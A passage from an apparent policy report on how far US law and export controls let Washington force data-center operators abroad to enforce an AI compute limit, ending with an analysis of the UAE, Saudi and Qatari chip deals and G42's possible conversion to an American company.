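If American companies run all 26 regions in the United States and none of the 22 in China, they run 61 of the 84 regions elsewhere, or 73 percent. The true figure could be slightly different, since Chinese companies may run a few regions in the United States and American companies may run a few in China.

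That is very close to the 75 percent from the Richardson data, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the Oxford researchers chose nine providers in advance, none of them Korean, Indian, Taiwanese or from the Gulf. A large local operator in Seoul or Mumbai could not have appeared in the results, however many chips it had. ITPro quotes the researchers as warning that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

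Counting regions also gives a few old chips the same weight as a huge cluster of new ones. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, ran an earlier version of the census in October 2023 and interviewed people at cloud companies, who would not say how many chips each region had. Only nine regions worldwide then offered the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and eight of them were in the United States. The OECD's *AI compute* project now collects similar data automatically, but the data still don't show how many chips a provider has in each place.

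The earlier census shows how quickly these figures can become outdated. In 2023, the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies had eight cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain. Only one, in Saudi Arabia, offered any of the Nvidia AI chips that the researchers looked for. Stargate UAE and Washington's approvals of large chip sales to the Gulf came later, so neither the 2023 census nor the Richardson data is much help in predicting who will run the Gulf's compute.

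### Some allies have their own operators

An average across allies would be of limited use, because Washington would enforce a limit against one ally at a time. There seems to be no public count for 2026 of who operates the AI data centers in each allied country, but the available evidence suggests large differences between countries.

Australia is among the more dependent allies. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that having Australian companies own and operate enough compute to run all the AI the country needs would be inefficient and likely infeasible. If that is right, foreign companies will have to run much of that compute, and most of them will probably be American. Britain may be in a similar position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a data center that OpenAI's cloud partners built there as an example of infrastructure that is on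 an ally's soil but largely operated by foreign companies.

The French operators OVH and Orange were among the companies that appeared most often in the data Richardson and colleagues collected, but that doesn't show they have much AI compute. The three European providers in the Oxford census ran only six AI regions in total, while the European Union hosted 27, so American or Chinese companies ran at least 21 of those. European governments want to change this by building independent clouds, and France has plans for a gigawatt-scale site, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such projects at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

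It is less clear who operates the compute in South Korea, India and Taiwan. The $10 billion of projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator might belong to strong local companies, or the researchers might not have found the operator's name. In Lehdonvirta and colleagues' 2023 census, American and Chinese cloud companies had four regions with AI chips in South Korea, three in India and one in Taiwan. Most of those regions offered only a chip from 2017, so they can't account for much of today's capacity.

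South Korea has no known major AI cluster in operation, so its case is mostly about the future. India's compute could grow quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the returns on a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries and ranked India fifth, but it would rise to second if it finished projects a year sooner. Local companies might run much of what India then builds.

Because of these differences, American companies could run three-quarters of allied compute overall and still run little of the compute that an enforcement order would need to reach. An ally is most likely to exceed a limit on AI if it has ambitious AI companies of its own, and such a country is also more likely to have local operators that can run those companies' data centers. A government planning to break the limit would have a reason to use those operators instead of Amazon.

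### Almost everyone uses American chips

The evidence is much stronger for chip suppliers. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information. American companies operated projects with 56 percent of the AI value, but took part in projects with 93 percent when owners, funders and hardware suppliers were also counted. So more than a third of the AI value was in projects that involved an American company but had no known American operator.

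The Oxford research supports the same conclusion. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on it, says that only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers and that American chipmakers account for over 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators. The exact percentage may be off because the census counted cloud regions rather than chips, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

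Allies also currently have few alternatives. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Huawei is trying to fit its chips into existing African data centers, and that the Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. Nvidia's chips are American in design, but factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them.

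The evidence therefore clearly supports "most" only for chip supply, where "nearly all" would be more accurate. American companies probably also operate most AI compute outside the United States and China, by value, but that has not been shown for allies as a group and may well be false for South Korea or India. Public figures don't show whether American companies own more or less than half of the chips in allied countries. It is awkward for Washington that the evidence is strongest for chip supply, because suppliers give it slower leverage than operators do.

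## What can American law make a company do with a data center abroad?

Suppose there is a limit on AI compute, and the tenant of the imaginary campus, the ally's leading AI company, is halfway through a training run that will exceed it. American officials want the operator to stop the run, and they need a statute that authorizes the order. Several come close, but Congress wrote them to control sensitive goods, put pressure on hostile governments and collect evidence of crimes, so officials would have to stretch their meaning somewhat to use them against an ally's training run.

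### Export controls follow the chip

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It is the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rules on civilian goods with military uses. Congress authorized BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, as BIS explains in a rule in the Federal Register (2026). A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who holds an item, or how it is used, within one foreign country.

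These rules apply to anyone who handles a controlled item, including foreigners. The local fund that owns the campus's chips could break American law by selling them to a prohibited buyer in the same city.

Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips may never pass through the United States, but BIS can still regulate them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the October 2023 revision of the rule, which requires sellers anywhere in the world to get a license before supplying advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

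For other customers, the need for a license depends on the destination. The 2023 rules required one for advanced chips going to many countries, including Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, although BIS presumed it would approve those sales unless the buyer was a restricted-country company. The rules did not list Japan, South Korea or Britain. BIS could therefore refuse a license for chips going to a data center in the Gulf, but to do the same in South Korea it would first have had to create a license requirement.

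BIS could do that quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, and in November BIS added five more countries to those that need a license, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

BIS can also require a single company to get a license for particular items, customers or destinations by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS generally ties these letters to a use it already restricts. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the latest version, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up serving companies from restricted countries. BIS would have to make exceeding a compute limit a restricted use before it could send a similar letter about the ally.

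The penalties are the same for all these controls. Under the U.S. Code, a person who willfully violates them faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving willfulness. According to BIS's *Penalties* page, the maximum is $374,474 per violation (as of January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that sells $1 billion of chips without the required license could therefore be fined up to $2 billion. The government can also revoke the company's license and prohibit it from exporting, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). A hyperscaler that ships servers to dozens of countries would probably fear an export ban more than the fine.

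### What a license can demand after delivery

When BIS controls a sale, it can also demand promises about what happens afterward, as it did in its January 2026 rule on chips for China.

BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to customers in China. Under the new rule, it considers them case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications. Some concern the sale itself. For example, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Others concern the data center that receives them:

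- It must screen its customers to keep out prohibited remote users, and the exporter must send BIS a description of the screening procedures.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or any of six other places.
- If the data center rents out the chips, it must not transfer the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to any user that the license does not name, unless BIS agrees.
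- It must not give military users and other prohibited parties remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them.

The condition on model weights addresses a problem from the nuclear cases: BIS is trying to control the product as well as the equipment.

The rule also contains something like a ceiling on a country's compute. For any given chip, the total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of computing power) shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of what is shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The ceiling doesn't limit how buyers use the chips, so a Chinese company could still put all 500,000 into a single training run.

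This technique does not require the customer to be Chinese. BIS could probably license chips for a data center in an allied country on condition that the operator report every large training run and stop any that exceeds an agreed size. This is an inference from the January rule, since BIS has not used a license to impose a general training limit on an ally.

A weakness of this technique is that the exporter makes the certifications, but the data center has to keep most of the promises, and a chip seller may know little about what its customer does a year later. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. At a foreign data center, it would be limited to methods that the host government tolerates.

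### Rules for American companies and engineers

BIS also controls what Americans do abroad, even when they handle no American goods. Under section 744.6 of its regulations, American people and companies need a license to perform any service that they know will directly assist with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries. Knowing includes being aware that the service is highly likely to do so. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) confirmed that this rule applies to a company that rents out computing power.

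In October 2022 BIS added restrictions on Americans' dealings related to advanced chips and supercomputers. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that these, too, apply anywhere, even when no controlled product is involved.

BIS (2025) then warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence work in arms-embargoed countries, and that some activities might therefore need authorization. The legal alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* gives the example of supplying chips to a foreign cloud company while knowing that it will use them to train models for restricted parties with such purposes.

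If the tenant of the imaginary campus were training a model to design nerve agents, American law could already forbid the operator to help, with the same penalties as for illegal exports. But the tenant is training a large general-purpose model, and these rules depend on the purpose of the work. They therefore don't prevent an American operator from helping an allied company train a general-purpose model of any size.

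### Emergency powers reach services directly

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) suits the officials' purpose better. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act gives him broad powers over transactions with foreign persons. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most of the resulting sanctions, which bind Americans and American companies wherever they operate. The maximum criminal penalties match those for export violations.

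Sanctions can cover services as well as goods. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of an American cloud company with a user in Iran. BIS might not count this as an export, because no software leaves the company's servers, but Treasury would count it as exporting a service to Iran. By the same logic, the president could forbid American operators to sell the tenant any computing, or more than a stated amount.

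To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president would have to declare that a friendly country's AI company creates a national emergency, and keep the emergency in force for as long as the limit lasted. Presidents have declared many such emergencies, so the legal obstacle is fairly low, but the political one is higher. Heim and colleagues warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that critics could see a permanent emergency as government overreach even when it only supports oversight of foreign cloud customers. They also point out that IEEPA concerns foreign persons. It would therefore not restrain an American company training the same model in Texas, and the ally would certainly notice the difference in treatment.

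### Seizing the records

Congress passed the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018) after American investigators had trouble obtaining evidence that American cloud companies stored in foreign data centers. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant or similar demand, even if the servers are abroad. A provider that refuses risks being held in contempt of court.

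Investigators might use such a demand to learn who rented the campus's machines, how many and for how long. But they would normally need a criminal investigation first, and exceeding a compute limit is not a crime under American law. The act also doesn't let them order the operator to stop serving the tenant. The demand would be useful for proving that someone had violated a license or a sanctions order.

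### Is renting out a chip an export?

Export law, the most developed of these tools, has a gap. In a 2009 opinion, BIS advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside its regulations, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. It added that the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. BIS later referred to this position when a company asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

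The advice was sensible when companies asking about the cloud wanted to store data and run ordinary programs. But after BIS restricted AI chips, Chinese companies still appeared able to rent them lawfully abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

There was always an exception for hardware exported with conditions. BIS advised in 2009 that if it had allowed an export on condition that certain people not use the machine, the condition still applied when the owner used the machine to provide a cloud service. But BIS then exempted services that pool so many machines that no one can tell which one a given customer is using. An operator would have trouble relying on this exemption today for a large training run, since it bills the customer for particular machines and reserves them for weeks.

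Congress has considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access under ECRA, as it already can exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and would extend ECRA's penalties to those who provide such access illegally.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as any foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters talk mostly about China, but it is not limited to Chinese users. Engineers at the ally's company who log in from the capital to machines on a campus outside it appear to meet the definition. If the bill is enacted, BIS could regulate the operator's service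 to the ally's company without an emergency declaration and without waiting for the next shipment of chips.

The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* tracker. Its Senate sponsors acknowledged, in Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". The bill had still not become law in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule restricting the computing power that foreign data centers may provide to restricted-country companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for the whole rule, particularly since BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the power. Any company that challenges the rule in court is likely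 to bring this up.

### What an operator could do, and what it must do

Even a well-drafted order is useless if the operator can't carry it out. In the most careful account of what operators can do, Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that provide compute.

As a *securer*, the operator protects the machines and the models on them from theft and sabotage. As a *record keeper*, it records who its customers are and how much compute they use. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' claims about who they are and what they are doing. As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

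Of these, record keeping is the easiest, because operators already need the information to send bills. They can use it to estimate the size of a training run:

compute used = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

A tenant might use 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the chips would perform roughly 10^26 operations in 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The operator knows exactly how many chips the tenant is using and for how long, and it can estimate their speed. Halfway through the run, it can tell roughly when the tenant will cross a threshold of 10^26 operations.

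Verification is harder. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified different types of AI work with 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers produced most of the test data themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data center. A 5 percent error rate may also be too high if every mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Operators cannot check finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking at the customer's code or data, but a limit on compute does not require those details.

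Operators can easily cut off a customer's whole account, and they already do. They cannot yet block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. On the imaginary campus, the officials would therefore be asking the operator to cut off the whole account, which is crude but technically simple.

American law requires only parts of these roles.

| Role | Required in some cases | Still a proposal |
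|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protection of health and defense data; security measures under some chip licenses | General security standards for advanced AI |
| Record keeper | Export records; evidence that investigators lawfully demand | Records of large training runs by all customers |
| Verifier | Screening under sanctions, chip licenses and rules on Chinese access | Checks on the size of a training run |
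| Enforcer | Refusing sanctioned customers and prohibited uses | Stopping a run that exceeds a compute limit |

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large AI model. The rule would have carried out two instructions from presidents acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

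A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications criticized the broad identity checks as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American companies' competitiveness. Commerce apparently never finalized the proposal, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The proposal would not have helped the officials stop the tenant even if it had taken effect. It would have let the government make an operator restrict a foreign customer, or a whole country, but only over a pattern of malicious cyber activity. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training an advanced model that someone might misuse later. They argued the government would need new powers for that, ideally with formal rules on who may use how much compute and a process for appeals.

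No federal statute appears to cap the compute a company may use to train a model, at home or abroad. The 10^26 figure in Biden's order was a reporting threshold, and a company that reported its run could continue it. Officials therefore couldn't simply order an operator to enforce an existing American limit. They would have to set the limit in a license or an emergency order, or ask Congress for a new law.

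Heim and colleagues also point out that some AI companies own their data centers, and others have close financial ties to the company that owns them. Both sides then profit from the training run and have a reason to misreport it, a problem that no new power over customers would solve. If the American operator held a stake in the ally's AI company, the government would need someone to check the operator too.

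### Refusing new chips and switching off old ones

Export law is strongest before delivery, when BIS can refuse a license. But the chips the tenant needs for its run are already on the campus.

Export law might reach installed chips in two ways. The first is the in-country transfer. In the November 2026 rule, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that requires authorization, even if the chips never leave their racks. For this to work against the ally, BIS would have to define training above the limit as a prohibited use. The tenant could reply that its use has not changed, because it was training models on these chips before the rule existed and still is. It is hard to say who would win.

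The other is General Prohibition Ten, a BIS rule that forbids anyone to use, service or finance an item when they know that someone has violated the export regulations in connection with it. BIS has warned that this may apply to certain Chinese AI chips. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* advises that data centers that had already installed these chips would need to stop using them unless someone obtained authorization.

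The chips on the imaginary campus came from a lawful American sale, so General Prohibition Ten does not apply to them yet. It might apply if BIS had made a compute limit a condition of the original license and someone violated that limit. The prohibition would then cover the American operator, the local fund, the tenant, and any local company that later took over the machines. However, BIS would have had to set that condition before the chips shipped. An emergency order could stop the American operator sooner, but it might not bind the operator's local replacement.

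## Why does Washington want Gulf data centers in American hands?

An order to an American operator is much less effective if a local company can take over the machines. Before chips reach the Gulf, Washington has tried to influence who will run them. Since 2025 the Commerce Department has approved advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar on terms that mostly favor American companies. In July 2026 it even suggested that the UAE's leading AI company should become American.

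### From a near ban to 35,000 chips each

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023 because officials feared the chips would end up in China. Mackenzie Hawkins of Bloomberg reports in *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE* (2025) that the Biden administration slowed approvals while it prepared a global framework that capped the number of chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration declined to enforce that framework and negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time.

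Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, did much of this work for the UAE. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes him as a key intermediary with the United States. He also chairs G42, which is building the Stargate UAE cluster and wanted to buy the chips he was requesting from Washington. During his visit in March 2025, the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, which helped its case, according to Fortune (2025). After meeting Tahnoon, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that China was catching up fast and that the country with the fastest-growing "partner ecosystem" would win.

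The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. According to Hawkins, Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and the UAE promised to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. The centerpiece was the UAE-US AI Campus, which begins with Stargate UAE and has OpenAI as an anchor tenant. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* notes that the facility belongs to G42, but American customers will use and resell the computing power.

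American officials then hesitated over the Emirati share, and some weighed whether to sell chips directly to Sheikh Tahnoon's company at all, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. When BIS issued the first licenses in October 2025, for several billion dollars of Nvidia chips, they covered only American companies such as Oracle. G42 responded that it had the security to own such chips as well as house them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Microsoft also had to satisfy "very strict conditions", its president, Brad Smith, said, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

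G42 got its approval on November 19, 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized it and Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. G42's maximum was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the May plan. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

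The Saudi approval also came with a promise of more investment in the United States. The crown prince raised the planned total that week from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). One of Humain's most prominent projects is a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's company xAI, so an American company would again use much of what a Gulf company built.

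### What the July rule gives, and to whom

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a license. Until July 2026, the UAE was in two groups for countries that raise proliferation concerns, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missiles. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved it from both to A:5, the most favored group, which includes allies such as Britain and Australia.

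Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule mostly widens access to exceptions from licensing, although press reports described it as making sensitive American technology license-free for the UAE. The most important exception is the Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters ship certain military items, satellites and industrial technology without applying for a license each time. Exporters can use it for the UAE only if BIS has approved the final recipient and every end user.

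BIS treated AI chips separately. It does not generally enforce its license requirement for advanced chips in A:5 countries, so the move alone would have ended enforcement in the UAE. BIS therefore wrote an exception to keep it going. The UAE now belongs to the most favored group but still faces chip controls that the rest of the group does not, except for these approved recipients:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, may receive chips without a license and use the Strategic Trade Authorization. State-owned companies do not share this status.
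- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries** may do the same. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their status has no expiry date.
- **G42 and its cloud business, Core42,** may receive chips without a license, but they do not get the Strategic Trade Authorization. Their status expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise.

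Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS's restrictions on dangerous end uses and prohibited users still apply to everyone.

The rule favors American users. Its exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips, and the buyer does not have to be on the list. An Emirati fund could apparently pay for chips that go to Oracle, much as a local fund bought the chips on the imaginary campus.

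Washington also gave up some control, because the listed companies no longer need a license to which BIS could attach conditions. Conditions may exist elsewhere. In April 2026 the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress on a secure system called the Regulated Technology Environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But the July rule limits neither the number of chips a listed company may bring into the UAE nor the models it may train there.

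The rule is therefore a weaker limit on an ally's compute than the November 2025 approval, which at least set a numerical limit. BIS could bring back the license requirement quickly, but doing so would take a privilege away from eight powerful American companies.

Saudi Arabia got no similar upgrade. June Park, a political economist affiliated with Singapore Management University, tells EnterpriseAM that the UAE has a standing status, while Saudi Arabia has a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. She thinks the UAE's closer defense ties and more visible compliance system help explain the difference. The UAE has the better deal, but an American official who wanted to hold a Gulf state to a limit would probably prefer the Saudi arrangement.

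### What would make G42 American?

According to the introduction to the July rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The regulation itself contains the expiry date but not that condition. It therefore doesn't require BIS to renew G42's approval if the company becomes American, or to refuse renewal if it stays Emirati.

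Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. It might incorporate in an American state, move its headquarters, sell a majority of its shares, or place its most sensitive business under American control with a separate board. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*, citing Bloomberg, mentions a new American entity as another possibility.

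These options would give Washington very different amounts of control. If Sheikh Tahnoon moved G42's incorporation to Delaware and kept his shares, the company would be American on paper, but its managers and machines would still be in Abu Dhabi. If he sold a majority to a company like Microsoft, G42's managers would answer to people with much more to lose in the United States. The rule calls the eight listed companies "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests the location of the head office might count, but BIS has not said so.

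The reports about G42's intentions don't quite agree. After the rule came out, people familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to The Jerusalem Post. In September Bloomberg reported only exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Neither report seems to have named a buyer. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial US ties and would comply with all applicable requirements, which commits it to very little. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status without restructuring the company.

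G42 has made large concessions before. To win Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and in February 2026 it built monitoring into its own data centers to American specifications. The Next Web reports that the permission G42 received for each concession was temporary.

Becoming American would hurt G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them the kind of legal and political control they would have over their own machines. If G42 were American, the CLOUD Act would apply to the data it holds for them. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, tells EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch". His comment suggests that G42's customers would expect American law to apply to a company with American owners.

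If G42 became an American company, that might matter more for a future limit on AI than another Amazon data center would. On the imaginary campus, Washington had no direct claim over the ally's own AI company. If that company were American, the nationality principle would apply to it both when it ran machines and when it trained models on them. An allied government that wanted to exceed a limit could no longer escape American authority by moving the work from a hyperscaler to that company, and would have to find another operator.

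If G42's status lapses at the April deadline, its suppliers will need licenses for new chips, but the chips it already has will keep running.

### Two-thirds of Qatar's chips

Washington's chip deal with Qatar favors American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement under which Washington will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 200,000 may go to data centers that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 to QAI, a state-owned AI company.

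The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) says that American companies will *own* those data centers, but the official announcement says they will be "operated by" American companies. That wording allows a Qatari owner, as on the imaginary campus.

Both numbers are maximums, so the deal allows an American majority but does not guarantee one. If American companies installed only 50,000 chips and QAI took its full 100,000, the Qatari company would have two-thirds of the total.

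| Approval | Local companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, October 2025 | None | Several billion dollars of Nvidia chips |
| UAE, November 2025 | G42, up to 35,000 chips | Already had licenses |
| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Humain, up to 35,000 chips | Not covered |
| UAE, July 2026 | G42 and Core42, no license needed until April 6, 2027 | Eight companies, no license needed and no expiry date |
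| Qatar, November 2026 | QAI, up to 100,000 chips through 2028 | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 |

The Qatari total is also about the closest current policy comes to limiting a friendly country's compute. It restricts how many chips Qatar can import under the deal but not how anyone uses them, and Washington is free to approve more. The deal's security terms cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, so their main purpose is to keep outsiders away from the machines. American companies will run most of the capacity if they fill their quota, but Commerce negotiated the terms with the Qatari government.

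The preference for American companies extends beyond the Gulf. BIS's November 2026 rule exempts recipients with American headquarters from its new license requirement for five countries if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Israel may be an exception. Nvidia said on November 30 that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips there by 2030, and The Wall Street Journal mentions no quota for American operators.

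### A war, a crypto company and a fund called MGX

The government has given several reasons for favoring the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the military campaign against Iran. The rule itself also cites trade, Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls, which a BIS officer stationed there helps monitor. BIS also says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its chip purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure.

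The war seems to have mattered a good deal. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years and directly approached the White House after the operation began. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* calls this a large concession to keep the UAE's support and argues that American companies could build in more reliable allied countries.

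The fighting also showed a drawback for countries that host American operators. Strikes in March hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked an Amazon data center in Bahrain because the site had helped provide intelligence to the American military. Just Security argues that the attacks confirmed earlier worries about putting important AI infrastructure in the region.

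Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspects another motive. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she objected on July 10 that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment fund MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that both firms were now getting favors from the Commerce Department. G42 gets chips without a license, and in one sentence of the rule, BIS says it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX.

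*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold its value against the dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August, Warren added an objection unrelated to anyone's finances. She wrote that, unlike every other member of A:5, the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups through which governments coordinate export controls. The rule's table supports her on the UAE, which appears in none of the columns for the four groups. Warren also cited a Politico report that the administration overruled career staff who had warned that the technology could reach China.

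House Democrats asked similar questions. *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, says BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that he had not discussed the UAE's export status with World Liberty or the Trump family, but did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. The Philadelphia Inquirer prints this denial of the broader charge: Trump's assets are in a trust his children manage, and "There are no conflicts of interest."

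The payments and their timing justify an investigation, but they don't establish that the investment bought the rule. The investment came four days before Trump's inauguration, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*. The rule came about eighteen months later, after the UAE had helped in a war. The clause about becoming American also doesn't fit the accusation well, because a rule meant to repay Sheikh Tahnoon would be unlikely to threaten his control of G42. The sentence about MGX is harder to defend, because the rule includes no reason for singling out an investment fund.

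The official reasons explain why Washington would reward the UAE, and the crypto investment might explain why it would reward Sheikh Tahnoon. Neither explains why G42 should become American, since either reward would have been simpler without the deadline.

### Legal control or shared interests?

The simplest explanation is that American ownership puts the machines under American law. Officials who worried about China approved American companies first and gave G42 chips only later, with a permission that expires. Warren's letter quotes a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications showed China planning to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. An American operator that let this happen would have to answer to Washington, and on this reading the April deadline is an attempt to make G42 answerable too.

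That explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. The official documents discuss trusted partners at length but don't explain why an American operator is easier to control. Commerce also describes the 2025 approvals as promoting "continued American AI dominance", and an administration that only wanted American companies to win business would also have favored them. Even if legal control was the aim, the purpose of that control was to keep China out. Nobody has reported a term that requires an American operator to limit how much compute its Emirati, Saudi or Qatari customers use.

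The other explanation is that these companies share interests with their hosts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent much of 2025 lobbying for looser export rules, according to Observer. Microsoft owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, has also invested in G42. Both investors share G42's interest in a steady supply of chips.

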